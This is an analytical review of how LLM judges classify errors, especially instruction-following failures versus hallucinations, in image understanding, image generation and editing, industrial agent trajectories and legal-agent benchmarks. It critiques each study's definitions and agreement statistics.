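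Two of the team's examples show how hard it is to apply the codes. In both, the agent Codex reads a dashboard to find the month with the highest profit margin and the year with the most volatile margins, and answers "May, 26.0%". In one example, the team treats this as the correct answer to half the question and labels it a format error. In the other, the team gives the correct answer as March, 15.3%, and labels the failure missing visual perception. The examples have the same task name but may come from different versions of the task. If the task was the same, the team judged the same answer correct but incomplete in one example and wrong in the other.

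The team also removes screenshots from the record of each run, so the judge has to infer visual errors from the agent's text, its actions and the expected answer. The team reports no comparison with human labels, so the codes are better treated as suggestions about what to investigate than as measurements.

### When judges agree on the total but not the types

Judges' breakdowns can differ even when the judges are given the images. In *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three judges assessed models' answers to 371 questions about satellite and aerial images. Each judge decided whether the answer or its reasoning contained anything that the image didn't support. If so, the judge could apply any of seven labels, including wrong objects, invalid reasoning and "semantic over-attribution", which means assigning something a role or function that the image doesn't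 show.

None of the labels covers instruction failure, but the prompt included an instruction not to guess, so every unsupported guess also broke that instruction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count these guesses only as hallucinations.

The table shows how the judges labeled GPT-4o's answers. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on 100 answers drawn from the study.

| Judge | Any hallucination | Wrong object | Invalid reasoning | Over-attribution | Kappa with people |
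|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.6% | 17.0% | 5.7% | 1.1% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 21.8% | 17.8% | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.3% | 28.6% | 6.2% | 11.1% | 0.50 |

The judges' overall hallucination rates are within about five points of each other, but their breakdowns by type differ widely. GPT-5.2 found invalid reasoning about three times as often as the other two did, and Qwen3-Max found over-attribution ten times as often as Gemini. GPT-5.2 is the best guide to the overall rate because it agrees closely with people. But people labeled only whether each answer contained a hallucination, so nobody knows which judge's breakdown is most accurate.

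Liu, Zhang and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if at least two judges flag it, but then give it every label that any of those judges applied. As a result, the combined rate of wrong objects for GPT-4o is 30.2%, higher than the rate from any single judge.

The majority vote may also be less accurate than GPT-5.2 alone. GPT-5.2 matched people on 95% of the 100 answers, Qwen3-Max on 75% and Gemini on 67%. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

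The choice of judge can determine whether a remedy seems to work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues developed RADAR, a method that zooms in on the relevant part of an image before the model answers. They tested it on GeoZero, a model built for this kind of image, and measured the share of answers with a factual hallucination, meaning a wrong object, attribute or location.

| Judge | Without RADAR | With RADAR |
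|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 45.0% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.9% | 63.6% |

RADAR probably helps, since the two judges whose ratings agree better with people's both showed a large improvement. A team using only Gemini would have concluded that RADAR made things slightly worse.

### Letting the judge name the error

A fixed list of categories can also miss the real problem. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) have the judge describe the most important problem with each low-scoring output in free text. A language model then assigns each description in turn to an existing type of problem or creates a new type. The result is a list of problem types with counts.

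This can reveal faults that no one thought to include. Chirkova and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer multiple-choice questions about dates, and it scored 4%. The judge's report listed 29 failures under "correct response judged as wrong". The model had answered, for example, "(A) 10/15/1924", while the scoring program accepted only "(A)". The researchers' system prompt hadn't asked for the letter alone. A judge that had to choose between instruction failure and hallucination would have wrongly blamed the model. After two rounds of changes based on such reports, the score rose to 62%.

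To test the descriptions, Chirkova and colleagues annotated 297 faulty outputs themselves, from tasks such as translation and question answering. GPT-4o's descriptions matched theirs 66.3% of the time, and Qwen-2.5-32B's 68.7%. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, determined whether the descriptions matched. Some mismatches were differences of emphasis, as when a person might write that the output hit its length limit and the judge that it was incomplete.

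Agreement on how to group the problems was much lower. The adjusted Rand index measures how similar two groupings are, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning no more similar than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial descriptions written to fit known groups, but 0.14 on the real ones. The counts in a report can therefore be wrong even when the names of the problems look sensible. For a task of rewriting toxic sentences, GPT-4o's report listed two refusals and the human report listed six.

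Chirkova and colleagues also tried asking judges for several problems per output, but the judges tended to list some that didn't exist. GPT-4o usually listed three, whatever the output. Because judges also reported problems in fully correct outputs, the researchers give them only outputs that have already scored badly.

These tests were preliminary and used older models, but they suggest that prompts like CocoaBench's could lead a judge to add unwarranted labels for completeness, which would exaggerate how often errors occur together. People assigned ReaLMistake's labels, so the overlap in its math problems doesn't have this weakness.

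## Generated images: missing objects, extra objects and false facts

A judge grading a generated picture often has only the prompt to check it against, so instruction failures and hallucinations are hard to separate, as in Continual-NExT's image-generation prompt. Pictures also have to show details the prompt doesn't specify. A picture of "three dogs in a park" has to give each dog a breed, a size and a pose, and has to show what covers the ground. If evaluators treated all unsupported content as hallucination, as many do for summaries, every generated picture would fail.

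Suppose a model receives the prompt "three dogs in a park" and draws two dogs and a frisbee. The missing dog is an instruction-following failure. The frisbee is harder to classify because, like the grass, it wasn't requested but is normal in a park with dogs. Evaluators disagree about whether the missing dog is also a hallucination and whether the frisbee is an error at all.

### Counting any mismatch as hallucination

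According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025), the term "hallucination" in computer vision comes from work on super-resolution, where it meant the useful technique of adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image. Its meaning has since shifted to a mismatch between a generated image and its prompt.

Their own definition covers any inconsistency with either the input or established world knowledge. They extend the distinction between faithfulness and factuality from Huang and colleagues' survey of language models to images, and divide faithfulness hallucinations into three levels:

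- **Object level:** the wrong type or number of objects.
- **Attribute level:** the right objects with the wrong color, shape or direction.
- **Scene level:** the wrong setting or the wrong relation between objects, such as a computer mouse above a book instead of to its right.

Drawing two dogs instead of three is an object-level hallucination under this definition. So is almost any other failure to draw what the prompt asked for, which leaves no separate category for instruction-following failures. The definition doesn't settle whether the frisbee is a hallucination, because the prompt neither mentions nor excludes one.

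The line between faithfulness and factuality is also unclear. One of the survey's examples of a factuality hallucination is an abdominal X-ray generated in place of the expected chest X-ray. The image could be an accurate X-ray of an abdomen. If the prompt named the chest or lungs, the fault is that the model drew the wrong body part.

### The scene-graph agent: comparing the picture with the prompt

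*Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination as inconsistency between the image and the prompt, and leaves factual errors aside. Its system turns the image into a scene graph, a network of objects, attributes and relations, and checks the graph against the prompt.

1. A detection program finds the main objects in the picture.
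2. A vision-language model, BLIP-2, identifies the color, shape and texture of each object and describes how pairs of objects are related. Software works out their relative positions from coordinates.
3. A grammar parser breaks the prompt into units such as "cat, on top of, sofa". A language model turns these into questions with expected answers.
4. A language model answers the questions using only the graph, without access to the picture.
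5. Software records each wrong answer as an object, attribute or relation hallucination and calculates a score from the total.

"Object hallucination" covers both missing objects and extra ones, so the missing dog and the frisbee get the same label.

In practice, the system might miss both. A question about whether the picture contains dogs would get the answer "yes", and it is unclear whether the word "three" would lead to a question about their number. No question based on the prompt would mention a frisbee. Software could find the frisbee by looking for objects in the graph that the prompt doesn't mention, but the paper's account of the method doesn't include this step. The system might also report the park as missing, since Qin and colleagues found that it struggles with landscapes, possibly because the detector treats them as background.

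To test the system, they had annotators score 12,000 pictures, made by three versions of Stable Diffusion from 1,000 prompts, on a seven-point scale:

| Score | Picture |
|---|---|
| 1 | Off-topic or impossible to make out |
| 2 | More than two missing objects or wrong relations |
| 3 | One or two missing objects or wrong relations |
| 4 | More than two wrong attributes |
| 5 | One or two wrong attributes |
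| 6 | Contains objects the prompt doesn't mention |
| 7 | Matches the prompt perfectly |

This scale works like a precedence rule. If the worst fault sets the score, the picture with two dogs and a frisbee gets a 3 for the missing dog, and would still get a 3 without the frisbee. Annotators also did not treat additional objects of a requested type as extra, so a picture of five dogs could get a 7.

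The system's scores agreed only weakly with people's. The best version, which used GPT-4, had a Pearson correlation of 0.26 with the human scores, accounting for about 7% of their variation. An older metric, T2I-CompBench, reached 0.24, and both had a rank correlation of 0.27. To save money, Qin and colleagues ran the GPT-4 version on only about a tenth of the pictures.

With GPT-4, the reported F1 for each type of error was 0.81 for missing objects, 0.67 for wrong relations, 0.55 for wrong attributes and 0.45 for extra objects. It is unclear which human labels these figures rely on, because the seven-point scale puts missing objects and wrong relations at the same levels.

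The low figure for extra objects may partly reflect disagreement among the human raters. Image models prompted for a table tend to add chairs and cutlery, and the raters couldn't agree on which additions were acceptable. Until the evaluator writes a rule for this, the judge has no human standard to match, and any score for this category means little.

### I-HallA: reserving the word for false facts

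*Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which an image contains a hallucination when it misrepresents facts, including facts that the prompt doesn't state. For the prompt "a molecule of methane", the image should show four hydrogen atoms around the central carbon atom, even though the prompt gives no number.

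The I-HallA test was built in three stages. First, ten graduate students collected 200 prompts from science and history textbooks, each with a factually correct image, usually the textbook's own figure. Five image models then generated ten pictures each per prompt, and the picture with the most obvious factual error was kept from each model's ten.

Second, GPT-4o received each prompt with its correct image and, separately, with the faulty image from the image model DALL-E 3. It classified each image as factual or hallucinated and explained why. The students corrected and edited the explanations.

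Third, GPT-4o used the explanations to write five multiple-choice questions per prompt, 1,000 in total, and the students reviewed them. One question about methane asks how many hydrogen atoms are attached to the central atom, and its last option is "None of the above".

To score a new picture, GPT-4o answers the five questions about it. The score is the share of answers that match the stored ones.

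By this definition, the picture of two dogs and a frisbee contains no hallucination, because it shows nothing false about dogs or parks. The table compares the three definitions on this picture and some variants.

| Picture for "three dogs in a park" | Any mismatch with prompt or world | Scene-graph agent | I-HallA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | Hallucination | Hallucination | None |
| Three dogs and a frisbee | Unclear | Hallucination | None |
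| Two dogs and a frisbee | Hallucination | Two hallucinations | None |
| Three dogs, one with five legs | Hallucination | None | Hallucination |

I-HallA's definition seems the most useful of the three for distinguishing instruction-following failures from hallucination, because an evaluator can count departures from the prompt separately. Some errors are still both, such as a methane molecule drawn with three hydrogen atoms, which misstates a fact and isn't what the user requested.

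The scoring method also doesn't check whether an image follows the prompt before scoring its facts. If a model ignored the methane prompt and drew a dog, GPT-4o should answer "None of the above" to the question about hydrogen atoms. That answer would count as wrong and lower the factual score, even though the model's failure was ignoring the prompt.

Lim and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o's scores and those from 53 people, based on only ten images. Four were factual images and the other six came from the set chosen for obvious errors, so the scores should have been easy to rank. Because the people answered the same questions as GPT-4o, the result suggests that GPT-4o reads the images much as people do, but it doesn't test whether the questions cover the important facts.

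The correct images are a better check because they should score close to 1. They averaged only 0.86 in science and 0.87 in history, and nearly half would fail if a single wrong answer disqualified a picture. DALL-E 3 scored about 0.66 in science and 0.67 in history, so a good part of its shortfall may come from faulty questions or misreadings by GPT-4o. Its score also seems to reflect the worst of ten attempts at each prompt, not its typical output.

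In the second stage, GPT-4o classified many hallucinated pictures as correct, even though the students had unanimously picked the errors in them as the most obvious. This weakness is not visible in the overall correlation. GPT-4o classified each picture five times. On the history prompts, it was right at most once for 36 of the 100 hallucinated pictures, but for only 4 of the 100 correct ones. On the science prompts, the figures were 15 and 9.

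### FineGRAIN: one question for one kind of failure

*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on failures to follow the prompt. It defined 27 failure modes, including wrong counts, wrong colors and garbled text, with 25 to 30 prompts designed to cause each one. Five image models produced more than 3,750 pictures. A person labeled each picture only for the failure mode its prompt targeted.

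The automated judge first uses a language model (Llama 3 70B) to turn the prompt into a question, following a template for the failure mode. A vision-language model (Molmo-72B) answers the question from the image, and the language model then compares that answer with the prompt to decide whether the failure is present.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt "Three dogs" leads to the question "How many dogs are in this image?" For the picture of two dogs and a frisbee, the answer should be two, and the judge should report a failure. It would not report the frisbee, because the question covers only the dogs.

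The question is well designed because it doesn't reveal the expected number. Hayes and colleagues found that vision-language models did worse on some failure modes when also given the original prompt, because they tended to confirm that the picture matched it.

The judge agreed with the human labels 67.4% of the time on prompts where at least one image model had succeeded and at least one had failed. VQAScore, an existing metric that estimates how likely a picture is to show what a text describes, agreed 57.7% of the time.

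The figures are higher in a separate comparison of vision-language models, where Molmo matched the human labels in 76.5% of cases, InternVL3-78B in 75.5% and Pixtral in 74.2%. But people judged about two thirds of the pictures to be failures, so if this comparison covers all five image models, a judge that always reported failure would have matched about 67% of the labels.

Hayes and colleagues describe the judge as nearly as good as a person at detecting wrong counts and errors in long text. But human labelers marked every picture in these two categories as a failure, for all five image models. A judge that always reported failure would have agreed with every label, so the result doesn't show whether this judge would recognize a correct picture of three dogs. It is also unclear why the main comparison included these categories, since it was supposed to include only prompts with at least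 one success.

The judge did worst on the "surreal" category, where it disagreed with people on more than half of the pictures. The researchers suggest that this category is less objective than the others, but its definition may be the bigger problem. It defines the failure as producing bizarre elements "when not specified", yet the sample prompt is for a tarantula in glasses taking an exam. The judge is asked to describe any surreal elements. A picture that follows this prompt will have plenty of them, which the judge could easily report as a failure.

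Checking for requested objects is hard for judges even without such confusion. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2026), Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had AI researchers compare pairs of generated pictures on six attributes. Judges agreed best with people on "object adherence", but GPT-4o's kappa was still only 0.23, with a correlation of 0.50. The kappa was low partly because the raters used a five-point scale, and ordinary kappa counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement.

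### Planting errors in correct pictures

The errors in FineGRAIN were the image models' own mistakes, so the researchers couldn't control what was wrong with each picture. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, planted the errors themselves. They generated pictures with Gemini 3 Pro Image, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to propose a subtle error for each, and had the image model edit it in. Human reviewers then checked the edited pictures, leaving 1,844 planted errors in images. These include 84 added or missing objects and 82 broken constraints, such as a car in a picture that was supposed to have none.

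Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 judged the pictures. When they scored one picture at a time, the planted error made no difference to the score in 32% to 56% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt. When they compared the original and edited pictures side by side, they failed to pick the original 18% to 36% of the time. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing pictures in pairs.

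The study also included 519 edits that reviewers considered harmless because they didn't contradict the prompt. Adding a frisbee to a correct picture of three dogs would be harmless by this standard. A good judge should respond to the planted errors but not to the harmless edits.

The next table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro reacted to each. The judge reacted if its score changed, if it chose the original over the edited picture, or if it gave the edited picture less than full marks when it had the original as a reference.

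| Method | Reacted to planted errors | Reacted to harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, simple prompt | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| One picture, separate criteria and rubric | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| Two pictures, separate criteria | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| One picture, with the original as reference | 78.3% | 69.6% |

Gemini reacted to harmless edits almost as often as to real errors. If every reaction counted as a flag, its balanced accuracy would be about 54% with three of the methods and 48% when it compared two pictures. Guessing would give 50%. The figure for pairs assumes that the study scored harmless edits the same way as errors. The other three judges showed the same pattern with pairs.

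This casts doubt on the recommendation to compare pictures. The judges may have preferred the originals because editing slightly reduced the image quality, or because they had to find some difference between two nearly identical pictures. Some harmless edits may also have changed the score only slightly or raised it, which the percentages don't show. Still, a high detection rate isn't much use if the judge penalizes a harmless edit like the frisbee as often as a missing dog.

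One of the judge prompts for comparing images includes an instruction to penalize images that "add elements not described in the prompt", but the human reviewers treated such additions as harmless unless they contradicted the image prompt. This mismatch can't be the main reason judges reacted to harmless edits, because they did so even more often with the judge prompt in the table, which lists criteria without this rule.

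### A rubric for invented objects and broken constraints

FineGRAIN's questions come from the prompt, so they can't cover unrequested objects such as a frisbee. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) avoids this problem by showing the image to the model that writes the criteria.

The study, from August 2026, tested four image models on 48 difficult prompts. For each picture, GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a list of requirements from the prompt, each worth 1 to 10 points. It also wrote a list of errors that the image model might have introduced, with penalties of 1 to 10 points. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then decided which requirements the picture met and which errors it contained. The final score is

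score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ points possible × 100,

with a minimum of zero.

The judge also assigns each fault one of 11 codes. The picture of two dogs and a frisbee would get "miscount" for the missing dog and "hallucinated observation" for the frisbee. A requested object that is completely absent has its own code, and so does a broken constraint. These codes separate instruction failures from invented content in more detail than the other image benchmarks here do.

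The codes are supposed to be mutually exclusive, but they overlap when an instruction forbids something. If the prompt were "three dogs in a park, with no toys", the frisbee would be both an unrequested element and a broken constraint. The paper gives no rule for choosing between the two codes. "Constraint breach" isn't among the most common codes for any of the four image models, so the results offer little evidence of how the judge handles the overlap.

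Abdoli and colleagues also tried to prevent the rubric from counting one fault twice, but their own examples show that this can still happen. In one, the model Hunyuan 3.0 was given a prompt for four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8, but it drew three boys and garbled the numbers. The picture lost 10 points for the missing boy because the number of swimmers was wrong, and 8 more because "all four" weren't preparing to dive. It lost 10 points for the garbled numbers as an unmet requirement and apparently another 4 as an error. The picture scored 13.7, but would have scored 37.3 if each fault had been counted once.

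In another example, the judge contradicted itself. It decided that a sign in a picture by FLUX.2 read exactly "1118 PRINTERY RD.", as the prompt required, and awarded full points. It then deducted points for garbled characters on the same sign, partly because of the letters "RD".

Overall, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The error codes suggest different weaknesses. Ideogram left out requested elements 24 times and invented elements 12 times, while Hunyuan's most common fault was garbled text. But the researchers did not check the judge against human labels, and the judge belongs to the same model family as Gemini 3 Pro Image. The large gap between the top two and the bottom two is probably real, but the 2.5-point gap between Gemini and FLUX.2 could easily be due to judge bias or to chance, since each model made only one image per prompt.

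### Editing: requested and unrequested changes

When a model edits a picture, the judge can also compare the result with the original, which partly solves the problem of judging extra objects such as the frisbee. Suppose a user supplies a picture of two dogs in a park and asks for a third dog. If the model adds a dog and a frisbee, it has made the requested change and an unrequested one.

Some evaluations combine instruction-following failures and hallucination in a single score, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, describes a common "semantic consistency" score that covers both how well the edit follows the instruction and whether it avoids unintended changes. If a model is asked to add a dog to a picture of a park, a low score could mean that it never added the dog, or that it added the dog but also changed the park.

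In the evaluation from *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026), a paper on an editing method, the judge scores unintended changes separately and is instructed not to penalize requested ones. The other two scores, which include visual quality, don't measure whether the model made the requested change. A model that returned the original picture could therefore do well on all three. As in FACTS, the evaluator needs a separate check for whether the model did the task.

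*ImageEdit-R1* (2026), a paper on another editing method, includes such a check. Its judge gives up to 4 points for carrying out the instruction, 3 for image quality and 3 for preserving the rest of the picture. Three annotators scored 100 edits using the prompt given to the judge.

| | People's average | Judge's average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested change (out of 4) | 2.84 | 3.43 | 0.66 |
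| Image quality (out of 3) | 2.38 | 2.41 | 0.43 |
| Preservation (out of 3) | 2.73 | 2.26 | 0.59 |

The paper treats these correlations as reasonably good agreement, but the averages show that people and the judge disagreed about the main weakness. People took off 29% of the available points for failing to make the requested change and only 9% for changing other things, while the judge took off 14% and 25%. A team that relied on the judge would probably try to fix the unrequested changes, when the main problem was failure to follow instructions.

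Correlation can't reveal this, because it stays the same if a judge adds half a point to every score. Average error is better in this respect. For *UniREditBench* (2025), six experts scored 200 edited pictures, and GPT-4.1's scores differed from theirs by less than one point on average. But an error of less than one point can still be too large. In *ImageEdit-R1*, errors of 0.59 points in the judge's average for requested changes and 0.47 in its average for preservation were enough to reverse the diagnosis.

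## Industrial agents: finding an error is easier than naming it

An edited picture is a single result that a judge can compare with the original, but an AI agent uses tools over many steps, so the judge has to work out where the agent went wrong as well as how. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on agents that monitor industrial equipment.

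The Trajel dataset contains 225 trajectories from six models working on 42 tasks. A trajectory records the agents' steps in order. Each step lists the agent, its reasoning (the "thought"), its tool call (the "action") and what the tool returned (the "observation"). Separate agents retrieve sensor data, model the equipment's state, analyze readings over time, handle work orders and write the final answer.

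In one trajectory, the user asks whether the water flow in Chiller 6 showed any anomalies in a particular week. One agent downloads the data and confirms that it includes the right sensor. A second runs the anomaly detector, which returns nothing. The last agent then reports that anomalies were detected.

### The five types

Badave and colleagues count a thought or action as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the earlier observations, the task or the agent's role. They distinguish five types, shown here with invented examples.

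| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A claim contradicts the data | The sensor reads 6°C and the agent reports 16°C |
| Referential | The agent refers to something absent from the earlier steps | It cites a pressure reading that no agent retrieved |
| Logical | The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises | It notes that every reading was normal and concludes that the chiller is failing |
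| Procedural | The agent skips, reorders or makes up a required step | It calls the analysis complete without running the anomaly detector |
| Scope | An agent acts outside its role | The agent that downloads data diagnoses the fault itself |

Procedural and scope errors most resemble instruction-following failures. Skipping a required step breaks the task's instructions, and acting outside a role breaks the agent's standing instructions, even if everything the agent says is true. These two types make up 144 of the 247 labels that reviewers assigned (58%). But the procedural category also includes false claims to have completed a step, which are invented content. The published counts don't separate these claims from skipped steps, so readers can't tell how many of the "hallucinations" were only failures to follow instructions.

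Reviewers assigned several types of hallucination to nearly half of the trajectories that contained any. Much of this overlap may come from separate errors in separate steps. In the chiller trajectory, however, a single false report fits several definitions. Badave and colleagues label it procedural and factual. It also seems referential, because the last agent bases its answer on "the results" when there are none.

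### Half of the sound trajectories flagged

One trajectory lacked a complete human verdict, which left 224 for the basic comparison.

| | Judge: hallucination | Judge: none |
|---|---|---|
| **People: hallucination** | 141 | 12 |
| **People: none** | 36 | 35 |

The judge's recall was 92.2%, its precision 79.7% and its kappa 0.456. It also flagged 36 of the 71 sound trajectories, a false positive rate of 51%, which makes the recall less impressive. Flagging every trajectory would have given an F1 of 0.812, not far below the judge's 0.855.

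Some of the 36 false alarms may reflect different standards. The judge's prompt defines hallucination to include skipping steps or stopping early, whereas the reviewers' guidelines require clear evidence of fabrication. The judge applied the procedural label 26 times where the reviewer did not, about 20 of them in trajectories the reviewer considered sound. Badave and colleagues also found that the judge mislabeled repetition and honest reports of tool errors as hallucinations.

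The judge's false alarms were uneven enough across models to change their ranking. Reviewers found hallucinations in 81% of Model_17's trajectories and 64% of Model_19's. The reported precision and recall imply that the judge flagged 83% of Model_17's and 88% of Model_19's, which makes Model_19 look worse.

### Agreement on the type

Badave and colleagues report 32 cases in which the judge and the reviewer both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location. They conclude that detecting a hallucination is easier than classifying it. HAD's accuracy figures show the same pattern.

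The paper's other results suggest more disagreement than that. The judge and reviewer both flagged 141 trajectories, but their type labels matched exactly in only 82. That leaves 59 mismatches, even before counting disagreements about where the error occurred. The paper doesn't reconcile the two numbers. Perhaps the 32 come from the reviewers' notes on whether they agreed with the judge, and they sometimes forgave a missing second label. Including the trajectories that both considered sound, the judge and reviewer fully agreed on 117 of 224, or 52%.

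Agreement also varied greatly by type.

| Type | Both | Judge only | People only | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 33 | 9 | 16 | 88.9% | 0.656 |
| Procedural | 78 | 26 | 17 | 80.9% | 0.613 |
| Factual | 50 | 24 | 15 | 82.7% | 0.595 |
| Logical | 4 | 6 | 17 | 89.8% | 0.211 |
| Referential | 3 | 7 | 14 | 90.7% | 0.176 |

Raw agreement is highest for logical and referential errors, the two types that the judge handles worst, because they are rare.

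The kappas also don't fully support the claim that detecting an error is easier than naming it. Kappa is higher for three of the types than for detecting any hallucination (0.456). A false alarm always counts against detection, but it counts against a type only if the judge chose that type. The judge has difficulty mainly with the two rare types and with finding every type that applies.

### Does the need to compare steps explain the pattern?

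Badave and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because a judge can find scope, procedural and factual errors from local evidence alone, but has to compare several steps to find logical and referential errors. This explanation is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of transaction agents in production, explains what judges miss with a similar distinction between defects within one turn and defects that depend on earlier turns.

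But the explanation conflicts with the paper's own account of the five types. Elsewhere, Badave and colleagues rank them by how much context a detector needs:

1. Factual errors need only the current step and the true data.
2. Referential and logical errors also need the earlier steps.
3. Procedural errors also need the required workflow.
4. Scope errors also need the agents' roles.

Scope has the highest kappa, but it would have the lowest if needing more context made agreement harder. The ranking is right that factual errors are easier to agree on than logical and referential ones, but it is wrong about the other two types.

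Rarity doesn't fully explain the low kappa for referential errors either. If the judge had the same recall and false positive rate for them as for scope errors, kappa would be about 0.55, which is lower than for scope errors but far above the actual 0.18. The judge's recall was much worse for referential errors (18%) and logical errors (19%) than for scope errors (67%).

Differences in wording may explain more. The judge's prompt defines a referential error as a reference to entities, systems or tools that "do not exist". Chiller 6 may well have a pressure sensor, so a judge following this prompt could pass the pressure reading that no agent retrieved. The prompt also redefines a scope error as answering a different question or changing the target of the task. An agent that queries Chiller 9 when the user asked about Chiller 6 makes this kind of error, which is an ordinary instruction-following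 failure. The judge can spot it by comparing the query with the question. (The high kappa for scope suggests that reviewers often applied something close to this definition, or that the same trajectories tended to fit both.)

The judge may also have lacked evidence. Its prompt has places for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and the final response, but no separate place for the observations. If the "thinking" didn't include them, the judge couldn't check whether an earlier result existed. Two studies that planted errors in agents' work show that this matters. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that judges needed the health-record system's responses to catch errors hidden in final answers, while the agent's reasoning added little. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that assessed only the outcome caught 34% of tool calls with invented arguments,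 while a judge that went through the steps caught all of them.

Badave and colleagues also suggest that the low kappas reflect real ambiguity, since two qualified reviewers could disagree about these types. Their data can't test this, because only one person reviewed each trajectory. *AlphaDiana* (2026) had two people label the same agent trajectories, using 17 error codes. Their kappa with each other was 0.472, slightly below the judge's average of 0.538 with them. Human disagreement could therefore explain much of why the kappas are low.

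Finally, the reviewers weren't fully blind. The paper says that they had no access to the judge's output, but also that each reviewer's file included the judge's verdict, with instructions to ignore it at first. Any influence would raise agreement mainly on the types that the judge named often. The judge named logical and referential errors only ten times each, so its verdicts could rarely have influenced reviewers toward those types.

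Running the judge again with the paper's definitions and the full observations would be a cheap way to separate some of these explanations.

### Yes-or-no judges with a reference answer

Judges do much better when they only have to decide whether a short answer is wrong. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used GPT-4o to label six models' answers to questions in English and Arabic. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, then wrote one sentence of reasoning and returned 0 or 1. One clear factual error was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated, but "I don't know" never counted. A human annotator who didn't know the judge's labels agreed with them on 91.1% of 180 answers (kappa 0.82).

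In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) similarly used GPT-4 to judge answers to questions about images. The judge compared each answer with the correct one, without access to the image, and flagged only invented objects, contradictions and completely wrong information. About two thirds of the questions had yes-or-no answers. On a sample of 200 answers, the judge matched the consensus of three experts 97% of the time.

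These results show that both judges label wrong answers well, but not that either could sort errors into types. If the correct answer to "Is there a cat?" is "no" and the model answers "yes", the judge can mark the answer wrong without deciding whether the model invented a cat, misread the image or ignored part of the question. Alansari and colleagues told their models to answer concisely, but the judge would pass a rambling answer with the right facts, so its score doesn't show whether the model followed that instruction.

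A reference answer doesn't remove the difficulty of naming an error. The judge of industrial agents also had an expected answer, which could help it recognize a wrong conclusion but not identify which earlier step caused it or which of five definitions the error fit.

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tested one judging setup on both finding errors and classifying them. The judge agreed with people on 92% of 200 answers when deciding whether each was correct. On another 200 answers, all of them wrong, it had to choose between a failure to retrieve information, a failure to use it and a hallucination. Agreement fell to 85%, with most of the confusion between the first two. That is still good, but the judge had only three categories to choose from and did not have to decide whether the answers were wrong.

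The mix of cases in a validation sample also affects its results. Alansari and colleagues sampled equal numbers of answers that the judge had flagged and passed, although most answers in their data were hallucinated. If the judge flagged 90% of answers and its flags and passes were equally reliable, agreement would still be 91.1%, but kappa would fall to about 0.62.

The 97% in HALP is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many of the 200 answers were hallucinated. The rate across the full dataset was about 10%, and a sample with that rate would contain about 20 hallucinations. If all six of the judge's mistakes were missed hallucinations, it would have missed 30% of them.

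In *AgentLTL* (2026), an LLM judge and a formal check agreed 77.6% of the time on whether agents' answers were grounded, almost the same as the 78.6% for industrial agents. But the 77.6% is even less informative, because both methods called most answers ungrounded and rarely agreed on which ones were grounded. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

### LexAgentHallu: a separate prompt for each family of errors

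One response is to turn classification back into a series of yes-or-no questions. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions about Chinese law. Its benchmark has 3,414 questions and groups 27 error types into seven families. Four families concern the law: citing authorities, stating legal doctrine, describing court procedure and applying rules to facts. The other three concern the agent's planning and reasoning, its memory and its use of tools.

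Each family of error types has its own judge prompt. The judge reads the full trajectory and decides whether each type in that family is present. For each error it finds, it quotes the evidence and identifies the step where the error began.

For legal errors, the judge has a checklist specific to each question. One question is about a salesperson who signs a contract without authority and stamps it with the company's seal. Its checklist gives the article of the Civil Code that the answer must cite, a similar article that a model might confuse with it, and the relevant facts. The checklist also marks error types that can't apply, such as a mistake about appeal deadlines in a question that involves no lawsuit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the checklists from verified answers, and legal experts reviewed them.

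With this design, the judge doesn't have to choose one label out of 27, but overlaps within a family still need a precedence rule. The authority prompt classifies citing a nonexistent law as a fabrication, citing a real law with the wrong article number as a misapplication, and citing the right article with the wrong paragraph as a "granularity error".

No such rule applies across families, so one mistake can count more than once. An agent that cites a real article for the wrong appeal deadline could get one label for misusing the source and another for misstating the deadline. This affects the paper's analysis of which errors occur together. Confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up doctrinal positions occurred together about seven times as often as expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect a common cause, but the judge may sometimes have labeled the same passage twice.

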